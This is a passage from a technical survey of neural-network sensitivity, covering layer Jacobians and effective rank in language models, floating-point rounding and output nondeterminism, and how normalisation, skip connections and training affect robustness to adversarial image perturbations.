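The gradient penalty and adversarial training resulted in similar amplification, but adversarial training gave twice the accuracy under attack. Low amplification prevents an attack from changing the answer only if the margin is large enough.

All three methods also lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points or more. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue that this trade-off isn't inherent in the task, since they prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. But the classifier they construct uses the distance to every possible image of a class, which a network has to infer from a limited sample. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 50 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images,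 so much of the remaining problem is generalisation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundaries directly in input space, across different kinds of inputs, architectures and training methods. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Changing the training method doesn't change how far apart the classes are, so the task itself can't account for those differences.

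## How small changes and rounding errors travel through language models

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and the scores determine which token comes next. Whether a small change inside the model alters the text depends on how the layers transform the change by the end of the residual stream, and on how close the highest scores are. Some small changes come from the hardware, which rounds almost every number it calculates.

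### Layer Jacobians of three trained models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Each Jacobian is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, or 2,560 in Gemma. Llama's layers fall into three groups.

| Layers | Condition number | Overlap of input and output directions |
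|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | about 10⁶ | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | 10² to 10³ | 0.30 |
| 20–31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 0.56 |

The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. The overlap compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. As the overlap rises, the matrices' departure from normality, by Henrici's measure, falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 near the output.

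A high condition number doesn't necessarily mean high sensitivity, because it can come from a very small smallest singular value. In the trained models, the largest singular value stays fairly stable through the middle and late layers, while the smallest falls close to zero at both ends of the stack. When a singular value is near zero, the branches almost exactly cancel the skip connection for some input change.

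The near-symmetry of the late layers comes from the skip connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity matrix from the Jacobian, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The size of the remaining matrix relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 in the early layers to 0.52 in the late ones, which fits the weakening of later branches in other Pre-Norm models.

They also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which they interpret as rotation at every depth. This percentage is weak evidence of anything learned, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with independent, normally distributed entries has on average only about 51 real eigenvalues, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

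Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians, but only for the last token's vector passed through each block without the rest of the text. A token that can attend only to itself always has an attention weight of one, so these Jacobians leave out changes in attention weights and any influence through other tokens.

### From thousands of directions to about seven

The last layer of Llama has an effective rank of about 436. Multiplying in the earlier layers one by one lowers this number, most steeply in the first few layers, until it reaches 6.7 for the whole stack. The effective rank for all 42 of Gemma's layers is 5.9.

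OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from training, so researchers can test whether the architecture alone causes the narrowing. The effective rank of the whole stack is about 326 in the untrained model and about 42 in the fully trained one. Both have the same architecture, so training must account for the difference. These figures give a factor of about eight, but the real one is probably larger, because the calculation kept only the 512 strongest directions of each product, which limits the untrained figure much more than the trained one. The paper describes a fall of two orders of magnitude, but that matches only a comparison of the trained model's whole stack with the untrained model's last layer, which has an effective rank of 4,006.

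Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether non-normality causes the narrowing. They rescaled the entries above the diagonal in each layer's triangular form, as they had when testing the product's size.

| Effective rank of the whole stack | Entries removed | As trained | Entries doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 56 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

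Removing the entries raises the effective rank about sixfold in every trained model but makes almost no difference in untrained OLMo. Random matrices of the same overall size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the size of these entries doesn't explain the effect. Another control kept each layer's triangular matrix but rotated it at random. The effective rank stayed low in Llama, at 16.5, but was 305 in OLMo, where the narrowing evidently depends on how the layers are oriented relative to one another. Non-normality is only part of the cause, since an effective rank of 45 is still only about 1% of Llama's 4,096 directions.

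This test multiplied averaged Jacobians, one per layer, each the mean over the 1,000 samples. The paper doesn't say whether the figure of 6.7 also comes from averages, but the test gives nearly the same number for the unaltered model, so it probably does. A product of averages need not resemble the Jacobian at any actual text. Suppose a layer has the following Jacobians for two texts:

```
text A:  | 1  0 |     text B:  | 1   0 |     average:  | 1  0 |
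         | 0  1 |              | 0  −1 |               | 0  0 |
```

The layer preserves every length for both texts, but the average erases the second direction. Averaging can also hide narrowing, if different texts keep different directions. The result therefore describes what the layers do in common across texts, and for a given text they may let through more or fewer than seven directions. Fernando and Guitchounts cite a separate analysis of Llama 3.2 3B that found a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. The nonlinear parts of the model were frozen at their current values in that analysis, so its matrix isn't the derivative either, but the agreement between the two results makes a learned narrowing more credible.

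### Stronger layers that don't line up

An effective rank says nothing about how large the surviving gains are. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured gains in Pythia, a family of small language models with public training checkpoints. The measurements cover all tokens of 16-token texts together, so they include the routes through attention. In the 12-layer model with 160 million parameters, we can convert the reported logarithms into these gains:

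| Pythia-160M | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Typical largest gain of a layer, relative to the growth of the stream | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Product of all the layers' largest gains | about 3 × 10⁴ | about 5 × 10¹³ |
| Largest gain of the whole stack | about 220 | about 1,050 |

Training made each layer much more sensitive, but the sensitivity of the whole stack rose only about fivefold, because the directions that one layer stretches most came to overlap less with those that the next layer stretches most. The same happened in the 70-million-parameter model. Fernando and Guitchounts similarly found that the strongest output directions of one Llama layer overlap with the strongest input directions of the next no more than expected by chance.

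The last two rows differ because layer-by-layer bounds are again loose. Here the bounds are evaluated at actual inputs, so neither unreachable activation patterns nor extreme activations can explain the looseness. Farid used only eight prompts and two very small models, so it is uncertain whether large models behave the same way.

### What each part of a block contributes

Jaca and colleagues measured each part of a block separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and got qualitatively the same results in Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

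| Part | Gain |
|---|---|
| Feedforward | largest gain above 1 in every layer; mean squared gain above 1 except in the first few layers; both highest towards the output |
| Attention | largest gain above 1 in every layer, growing roughly with the square root of the number of tokens |
| Normalisation | none along the activation vector, 1/r across it |
| Skip | 1 in every direction |

Here r is again the root-mean-square size of the vector. Part of the attention gain comes from shifts in the attention weights. This part would disappear if every token gave all its attention to a single token, but the weights in this model were spread widely enough for it to remain. The growth with the number of tokens could arise because, if N tokens all attend to the first one, a change in that token appears in N outputs, and the length of the total change grows by a factor of √N.

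Normalisation divides the branch's gain by r, and the skip connection adds the original change, so a feedforward gain above one doesn't show that the whole block amplifies changes.

Jaca and colleagues made slightly altered copies of one token's vector and followed the differences through the network. The differences grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to the initial change, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007, so the product of the layers' Jacobians described them well. The proportionality broke down for very small initial changes, because the model used 16-bit numbers and the differences couldn't fall below the rounding error.

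Jaca and colleagues see a parallel between this profile and the narrowing in Llama. The two studies agree on the early layers, where the differences grow fastest and the effective rank falls most steeply, but the parallel is weaker near the output. In Llama's late layers, the share of eigenvalues above one in size rises again, and blocks dominated by the skip connection should pass most changes on nearly intact, yet the measured differences shrank. Both findings can be true, because a change that has come through the early layers may lie in a few directions that the last layers shrink. But the studies used different models, and only Jaca and colleagues ran the blocks on whole texts, so the results don't show that the same mechanism produced both.

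### Very large activations as gradient dampers

The factor 1/r may explain why, in many trained language models, the first token's vector in the residual stream is vastly larger than the others (known as massive activations). Many attention heads also give much of their weight to this token, which is called an attention sink. In a Pre-Norm model, normalization removes the vector's size before each branch, so it isn't obvious why training makes the vector so large. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) looks for the reason in the backward pass.

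Attention gives token t an average of the value vectors, with weight aₜₛ on token s. If gₜ is the gradient with respect to that average, the gradient for the value vector of token s is

Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ.

Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the first token. Any part that their gradients share adds up to 500 times its size at the first token, while unrelated parts add up to only about 16 times their typical size. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, three other pretrained models and several models that Chen and colleagues trained.

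This gradient passes back through the normalisation layer before it rejoins the residual stream. RMSNorm divides it by r, so the gradient shrinks when the vector is very large. Measurements in the trained models fit this account. The gradients that grew most in the attention branch shrank most at the normalisation layer, and the size of the gradient in the stream usually changed little from one block to the next.

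These correlations alone wouldn't show that training enlarges the activations in response to the gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models in which each value vector v is multiplied by

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C),

where C is a learned constant. The first token usually has a small value vector, so the factor weakens its gradient. In a model with 300 million parameters, the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of its neighbours fell from 40 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, but the first token's activations became much smaller. The same happened when they left the forward pass untouched and applied the change only to the gradients. That control is good evidence for a causal role of the backward pass, although Chen and colleagues don't exclude other influences, such as the data or the optimiser, and studied only models built like Llama.

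The forward and backward passes use the same Jacobian, so the damping works in both directions, and a disturbance of fixed size in the first token's stream hardly reaches the branches that read it. But the large values cause problems when a program rounds activations coarsely. If an 8-bit format covers values up to 1,000 with 127 steps on each side of zero, each step is about 8, and values within about 4 of zero are rounded to zero. When Chen and colleagues used one fixed 8-bit scale for all of a layer's activations, their ordinary billion-parameter model almost completely lost the ability to find a fact in a text of 2,048 tokens, while the model with the modified value vectors kept much of it.

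### How computers round

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its scale. The gap between neighbouring numbers is therefore proportional to their size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares three formats by how they store 1.00012.

| Format | Gap just above 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
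|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 0.00000012 | 1.00012004 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.00098 | 1 |
| 16-bit with a wider range (BF16) | 0.0078 | 1 |

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. Between 2,048 and 4,096, FP16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two ones together first and then adding 2,048 gives 2,050. Graphics processors split long sums into parallel parts, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the order in which they combine the parts can vary with scheduling and with the number of requests processed together. The same model can thus compute slightly different scores for the same prompt.

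### Plateaus and jumps

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how such tiny differences travel. They added small changes to the input vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic, and recorded the final vector, from which the model computes its logits. They distinguish three regimes.

| Size of the input change | Response of the final vector |
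|---|---|
| Below about 10⁻¹⁰ | identical to the last bit |
| Somewhat larger | rounding errors dominate, and the direction of the change hardly matters |
| Large, such as 0.1 | follows the singular values of the Jacobian |

The boundaries depend on the input and the number format. The same pattern appeared at larger changes with BF16 and at smaller ones with 64-bit numbers.

In the first regime, the computer rounds the change away before it can have any effect. For one prompt, Islam and colleagues measured the largest change that had no effect along each of the 4,096 singular directions. This limit averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and was about the same in the most amplified direction, which had a gain of 615, as in directions with a gain near zero. This is expected if the limit depends on when a stored number first changes to an adjacent representable value, because that happens before the network has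 amplified anything.

They also increased the change in tiny steps and divided each movement of the final vector by the size of the step. The median of these slopes was exactly zero for both models and both sets of prompts, while the means ranged from 260,000 to 8.8 million, because most steps left the vector unchanged and a few made it jump. The jumps were small in absolute terms. The vector's largest movement over a whole sweep was between 0.0001 and 0.015.

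### Does this amount to chaos?

Islam and colleagues call this behaviour chaotic. In a chaotic system, arbitrarily small differences keep growing exponentially as the system runs, until they are as large as the system allows. But a single pass through a language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can multiply a small difference only by a finite factor. The slopes in the millions greatly overstate that factor.

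A function that rounds its input to the nearest 0.001 shows why. Overall, it follows a straight line with slope 1, but a step of 10⁻⁹ that crosses a rounding boundary changes the output by 0.001, giving a slope of one million, while all other steps give zero. These slopes still average 1 over a long sweep. In the language models, even the average was far too high, presumably because rounding in later layers pushes the final vector back and forth, and the lengths of opposite movements add up instead of cancelling.

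Another experiment by Islam and colleagues supports this reading. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest singular value of the Jacobian was 615.3, but an estimate from a single tiny change was above 900. They added small random noise to the input and averaged the outputs before calculating the slope, so that each run landed on a different part of the staircase. The estimate fell to about 600 with 10 runs and settled there with 100, close to the true value.

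A gain of 615 is large, but over 32 layers it amounts to a factor of 1.22 per layer. The model does amplify rounding errors, but the measurements show no sign of sensitivity beyond what the Jacobian describes.

A language model generates text over many passes, so a small difference could grow exponentially from one token to the next. Jaca and colleagues tested this by slightly changing the prompt's vectors and having the model always choose the highest-scoring token. In about 90% of the pairs they compared, the two runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. The distance jumped when the runs first produced different tokens, and exponential curves generally fitted this pattern poorly. Jaca and colleagues still consider this pattern a sign of chaos, but the separation they observed comes mainly from the choice of a different token, which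 replaces a tiny difference in the input with a large one.

### Bounds on the accumulated rounding error

Budzinskiy and colleagues derived a guarantee for the rounding error of a whole Pre-Norm transformer. Each branch adds some new error and multiplies the existing error by at most

1 + χ / (size of the stream at that branch),

where χ, in simplified form, collects the norms of the weights. The growing stream thus slows the growth of the error, as it does for gradients. For a network with M branches the results are

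| Growth of the stream | Growth of the error bound |
|---|---|
| none | e^(χM) |
| with the square root of depth | e^(2χ√M) |
| in proportion to depth | M^χ, or M² if χ is below 2 |

The weights of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, are so large that χ is far above one, and Budzinskiy and colleagues call their worst-case bound practically vacuous. When they compared the usual 32-bit calculation with a 64-bit one on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, the measured error grew much more slowly than the bound. Its growth was slower than exponential in the untrained model and exponential but slow in the trained one.

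They also multiplied the last matrix of every branch by a constant. As long as the stream grew in proportion, the absolute error did too, so the relative error stayed the same. Smaller branch outputs therefore don't by themselves make a model less vulnerable to rounding.

Attention sinks can reduce the rounding error in softmax. In the worst case, the rounding error of a sum grows with the number of terms, and softmax may add up a million terms in a long text. But if 100 tokens hold nearly all the weight, most of the other terms are too small to change the running sum. In one such example, Budzinskiy and colleagues bound the error at about 140 rounding units.

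### When a small change alters the next word

The logit of a token is the inner product of the final vector h with that token's row in the output matrix. If w₁ and w₂ are the rows of the two leading tokens, the first leads by

m = (w₁ − w₂)·h.

The classifier's margin, m, is the highest-scoring token's lead over the second. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, the second token can overtake the first only if the final vector changes by at least m / ‖w₁ − w₂‖ in a suitable direction, where w₁ and w₂ are the two tokens' output weight vectors. When the two tokens are nearly tied, m is close to zero and a rounding error can change which one the model picks.

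In the sweeps by Islam and colleagues, the average lead was between 0.54 and 0.98. It stayed constant to four decimal places in three of the four combinations of model and prompt set. In the fourth, Llama on TruthfulQA questions, the lowest lead averaged 0.50 and the mean was 0.54. Islam and colleagues then adjusted the input vector for the prompt about France to create a near-tie, and varied the vector in steps of 10⁻¹⁰ across a two-dimensional grid. About 16% of neighbouring pairs of grid points had different winning tokens. The pattern was just as irregular when one of the two directions had a gain near zero, so rounding determined the winning token there.

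Sampling makes the threshold less sharp. If a model chooses at random between two tokens and a disturbance shifts their probabilities by 0.001, the same random number leads to a different token in only one draw out of 1,000.

Rare flips still matter in long texts, because each new token becomes part of the input for all later ones. If rounding errors changed one token in 1,000 on average, two runs would have about a 63% chance of differing somewhere in their first 1,000 tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that the rest of the text can diverge after the first difference.

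A disturbance in the prompt can have this effect only while later tokens still attend to it. Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a window of the most recent tokens and varied the window's length. With very short windows, the altered runs diverged from the original almost at once. With intermediate windows they never diverged, because the first new tokens matched the original's and soon filled the window, so later tokens could no longer attend to the altered prompt. With long windows, later tokens could still attend to the prompt, and the runs diverged, but later than with very short windows.

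## What the remedies do to the sensitivity of trained networks

Researchers introduced careful initialisation, normalisation layers and residual connections to make deep networks trainable. Gradients and output changes pass through the same matrices, so it is tempting to infer that a network with these remedies also ends up with a stable output. That inference needs four premises:

1. The remedy gives the input-output Jacobian a moderate gain at the start of training.
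2. Training preserves that gain.
3. A gain that is moderate on average is also moderate in the worst direction.
4. If the gain at an input is small, small changes to that input can't alter the network's answer.

None of them holds in general, though some fail more badly than others.

### Is the gain moderate at the start?

Critical initialisation does keep the mean squared gain at one, and residual networks with small branches stay close to it. Batch normalisation without skips does not, since gradients in ReLU networks then grow by a factor of 1.21 per layer. But the absolute gain can also mislead, because what counts as a large change depends on how much the output varies between inputs. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, therefore divide one by the other:

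NLC = √( E[tr(J Σₓ Jᵀ)] / tr Σ_f ).

Here Σₓ and Σ_f are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and E is the average over inputs. The numerator describes how much the output would vary if the network continued in a straight line from each input, and the denominator describes how much it actually varies. A linear network has a coefficient of 1. The function √2 sin(10x), which has steep slopes but outputs of a standard size, has a coefficient of about 10.

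Untrained 49-layer ReLU networks with batch normalisation had a median coefficient of 7,376, not far from the 9,793 predicted by compounding a single layer's value. In plain ReLU networks with He's starting weights, gradients stayed the same size as depth increased, but the coefficient rose because the outputs for different inputs became more alike. The test error after training also rose. A remedy can therefore keep the gradient steady while the network becomes more sensitive relative to the differences between its outputs.

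### What training changes

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked two estimates of the Lipschitz constant during training. The lower estimate is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any training input, and the upper is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In a ReLU network of width 256 trained on a small dataset of one-dimensional signals, the lower estimate grew 63-fold. At a width of 65,536 it still grew 40-fold, although very wide networks are expected to stay close to their initial state.

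Growth is not a fault in itself, because an untrained network hardly separates the classes and must become steeper to separate them. Cross-entropy also rewards ever larger scores, but that can't be the whole reason for the growth, since the estimates grew similarly with squared error, which fixes the target outputs.

Depth mattered after training in a way that it had not before. Khromov and Singh fitted power laws to networks of width 64 with more than two layers, which we can convert into growth per doubling of depth:

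| Measure in the trained networks | Growth when depth doubles |
|---|---|
| Average norm over the training inputs | 2.3-fold |
| Largest norm over the training inputs | 4.1-fold |
| Product of the layers' norms | 10-fold |

The exponents are rough because they come from only five networks. At the start of training, the largest norm showed no such growth with depth. An initialisation that makes networks of different depths similar therefore doesn't keep them similar after training.

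Training with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, produced much larger estimates than training with ordinary gradient descent, and it moved the weights further from their initial values. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both the estimates and the test loss rose with width until the networks could just fit the training images, and then fell.

Extreme sensitivity at the start of training can persist to the end. Philipp and Carbonell trained 750 randomly chosen fully connected architectures on three datasets, with 40 learning rates for each architecture. The coefficient fell during training in the vast majority, but it stayed very large in networks where it began very large. The fall is compatible with the growth that Khromov and Singh measured, because the coefficient is divided by the variation in the output, which training also increases. The architectures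 differed in depth, activation function, normalisation and skips as well as in the scale of their starting weights, so the result concerns starting sensitivity as a whole and not weight scale alone.

### Average gain and the worst direction

In an image classifier, the largest gain must exceed the average gain. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers as input and outputs 10, so its Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values. If their squares sum to S, the root-mean-square gain in a random direction is √(S/3,072), while the largest gain is at least √(S/10). The network is therefore at least 17.5 times as sensitive in its worst direction as in a typical one, however it was initialised or trained.

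Measurements fit this. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested an eight-layer network without normalisation on altered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 79% when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel, but 52.9% when they made targeted changes of at most 0.03 per pixel, about 17 times smaller.

Averaging over inputs also hides extremes. Khromov and Singh found that the Jacobian norms of residual networks on CIFAR-10 were low at most images and high at a few. The largest norm in a sample seems to be a better guide to the extremes. In a toy problem with two inputs, the largest norm was 136 at the training points and 144 over a million points covering the whole domain, while the product of the layers' norms was 389. For a residual network on ImageNet, they blended the thousand images with the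 highest norms, and the norms at the blends were less than twice as large overall. The ImageNet search covered inputs near real images, where a classifier has to work, but not the far larger space of arbitrary inputs.

### Small gradients next to large changes

A derivative describes a function only very close to a point. Suppose a network gives one class the probability σ(100r), where σ is the logistic sigmoid and r is the distance to the decision boundary. At r = 0.2, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ below one, and the gain is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A straight line with this slope would reach a probability of one half after a distance of about 2.4 million, whereas the network's probability falls to one half at the boundary, only 0.2 away.

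In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly one and the computed gradient rounds to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. This is called gradient masking. If such an attack fails, its failure is not evidence that the boundary is far away.

In this example, the gain of the score is 100 everywhere, so measuring it would reveal the problem. But scores can also be flat in places. In the small two-layer network from the beginning, moving from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) leaves the output unchanged until t reaches one third, when the first neuron switches on and the gain jumps from 0 to 2.12. Ruling out a large change nearby requires a bound on the gain throughout the neighbourhood and the margin by which the leading class is ahead.

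Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found this kind of saturation in some misclassified images, whose Jacobian norms were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. They measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, which is small whenever a network is confident, whether or not it is right.

### Sensitivity and generalisation

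A low gain accompanies good performance on new data. Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks that differed in width, depth, activation function, starting weights and optimiser. To separate generalisation from trainability, they kept only the networks that fitted the training data perfectly or almost perfectly, including 2,160 on CIFAR-10. On every dataset, the average Jacobian norm at the test images correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy.

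They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice, such as correct or random labels, or small mini-batches or the whole dataset at each step. The choice that generalised better also gave the lower norm. This doesn't show that the lower norm caused the better generalisation. Random labels, for instance, force a network to memorise, which could raise the norm and the test error independently. The Jacobian of the scores predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities, so part of the correlation probably reflects the network's confidence.

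The norm also depended on where it was measured. Along a closed path through three training digits, it dropped sharply near each digit and rose between them, while along random paths far from the data it stayed level. Training had made the function less sensitive around the training examples, but not everywhere.

Philipp and Carbonell's experiments show most clearly that a network can be trainable without being stable. The networks with the lowest test errors had a nonlinearity coefficient between about 1 and 3 before training. Several networks with very high coefficients still reached a training error of zero or nearly zero, but they needed 64-bit arithmetic and tiny learning rates, in one case 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Most of the networks with high coefficients made many more errors when the test inputs changed very slightly. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a longer work on the same measure, likewise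 concludes that high values harm generalisation but not trainability.

### Batch normalisation under attack

Galloway and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation and attacked them with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Each cell gives the accuracy without batch normalisation, then with it.

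| Network and images | Unaltered | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers, house numbers | 92.6% → 94.5% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG, 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 69% → 58% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| VGG, 16 layers, ImageNet (top five guesses) | 90.4% → 91.5% | 60.7% → 65.4% | 32.8% → 22.0% |

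VGG is a family of convolutional networks without skip connections. The residual network in the "without" column used Fixup and kept one normalisation layer before the output. Normalisation raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy under attack in every row. Gradient masking doesn't explain the ImageNet result, because attacks computed on one network and tried on another showed the same difference.

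The effect of random noise was less consistent. According to *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020), batch normalisation reduces both the test loss and the sensitivity to random input changes. This need not conflict with the results from attacks, because random noise measures the average sensitivity across directions, while an attack is designed to find the direction that changes the output most.

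Galloway and colleagues connect their findings with the exponential growth of gradients in deep normalised networks, but this growth can't be the main cause in all their experiments. In one, adding a single batch normalisation layer reduced accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9% in a network with only two hidden layers, too few for the growth to compound.

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, blame the vulnerability of batch-normalised networks on the means and variances stored during training, which no longer fit once an attack shifts the activations. When they used the statistics of the attacked batch instead, without retraining, a 20-layer residual network's accuracy under an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 23.1% to 46.7%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. For a 16-layer VGG network, accuracy under attack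 rose only from 53.7% to 57.6%. In *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025), better estimates of the statistics raised accuracy under a weak attack from below 1% to between 25% and 32%.

Stored statistics can't be the whole explanation either, because the effect also appears with layers that store none. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, compared several kinds of normalisation in a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet:

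| Normalisation | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 28.0% |
| Batch | 76.5% | 19.5% |
| Layer | 71.1% | 17.4% |
| Group (layer normalisation within groups of channels) | 74.7% | 20.3% |
| Instance (each channel of each image separately) | 68.0% | 13.7% |

Benz and colleagues propose that normalisation helps networks learn non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small change to the image can reverse. They also compared the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy. Throughout ordinary training, the two gradients were less alike in networks with batch normalisation, so the linear approximation held over a shorter distance. Under adversarial training, batch normalisation made little difference to how alike they were.

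There is strong evidence that normalisation makes ordinarily trained image classifiers easier to attack, but the cause is unresolved. Accuracy under attack can fall because the gain is higher or the margins are smaller, and the tables don't separate these two effects.

### Can normalisation enlarge the worst case?

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that batch normalisation can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even if all weight matrices are orthogonal and there is no activation function. They treat the whole mini-batch as the input and, for simplicity, do not subtract the mean.

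A case with two neurons and two inputs shows how this can happen. Each neuron then has a pair of activations, which normalisation scales to length one. Let the weights rotate the pairs a and b into

a cos θ + b sin θ and b cos θ − a sin θ,

with θ below 45 degrees. If a and b are identical, both results are multiples of a, and after rescaling they are identical again. If a and b differ by a tiny angle, the second result is shorter than the first, and rescaling it enlarges the difference. We can calculate that the angle grows by a factor of 1/cos 2θ per layer. For θ = 18.4 degrees the factor is 1.25, which compounds to about 70,000 over 50 layers, as long as the angle is still small.

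The identical pairs form a matrix of rank one, and the slightly different pairs form one of rank two. Soleymani and colleagues therefore predicted that noise that adds new patterns to an image should do more harm than equally strong noise that repeats patterns already in the image. Their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 confirmed this. However, the matrix in the theorem is a mini-batch, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to a single image. The mechanism also depends on statistics computed from the altered batch, but a network in use normally has fixed statistics.

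Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If the sums that enter the normalisation layers have large variances, each layer has a small gain, and the bound on the Lipschitz constant shrinks exponentially with the number of such layers. But in deep normalised ReLU networks with He initialisation, the variances are below one, so each normalisation layer enlarges changes. The comparison also uses the same weights with and without normalisation, although training finds different weights in each case. Both theorems describe what can happen, but neither predicts how sensitive a typical trained network is.

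### Do skip connections make the trained function calmer?

At the start of training, skips clearly reduce growth. Among Philipp and Carbonell's random architectures, those with skips had lower coefficients than those without. They also had lower test errors than other architectures with the same coefficient, which suggests that skips help generalisation in some way besides lowering sensitivity.

Comparisons of trained networks with and without skip connections give conflicting results on robustness. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues' residual networks were much less robust to attack than their shallow VGG networks. On ImageNet, without normalisation, Benz and colleagues' 50-layer residual network kept 28.0% accuracy under an attack that left a 16-layer VGG network with 15.6%. The networks also differ in depth, width and much else, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the skip connections,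 which Galloway and colleagues leave to later work.

### Gradient size and the number of pixels

A gradient of constant length can still leave a network more vulnerable as images get larger. Let an image have d pixels. With He's rule, the first weights have a variance of 2/d, so the derivative with respect to each pixel is on the order of 1/√d, and the gradient's length doesn't depend on d. An attack that changes every pixel by ε, each in its most harmful direction, changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is on the order of

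ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2018) conjectured, from an analysis of untrained networks, that quadrupling the number of pixels doubles a network's vulnerability.

Part of the growth comes from how we measure the attack, since changing each of d pixels by ε moves the image a distance of ε√d. Enlarging two images of different classes also increases the distance between them. Galloway and colleagues object more directly that Simon-Gabriel's trained networks used batch normalisation, which may be why the prediction for untrained networks still held after training. Galloway's group enlarged MNIST digits and trained a network with two hidden layers, with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives accuracy under attack.

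| Image width in pixels | 28 | 56 | 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation, no weight decay | 66.7% | 53.2% | 47.6% |
| Batch normalisation, no weight decay | 22.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| No normalisation, weight decay | not given | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Batch normalisation, weight decay | not given | 66.2% | 65.1% |

With weight decay, the decline between 56 and 84 pixels disappeared or nearly did, so the number of pixels doesn't by itself make a classifier vulnerable. The first row also shows that the decline can occur without batch normalisation. The strength of the weight decay had to suit the image size. The enlarged digits also contain no new detail, unlike real high-resolution photographs.

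### Penalising the Jacobian

If the remedies don't control the final sensitivity, training can target it directly. The usual method adds a term to the loss:

loss + λ × (sum of the squared entries of J),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Novak and colleagues cite methods of this kind from 2011 and 2017. Computing J in full takes one backward pass per output, but a random vector v of length one gives a cheap estimate. For C outputs, C times the squared length of Jᵀv equals the sum of the squared entries on average. A single backward pass is then enough to estimate the penalty, although training must also differentiate the result.

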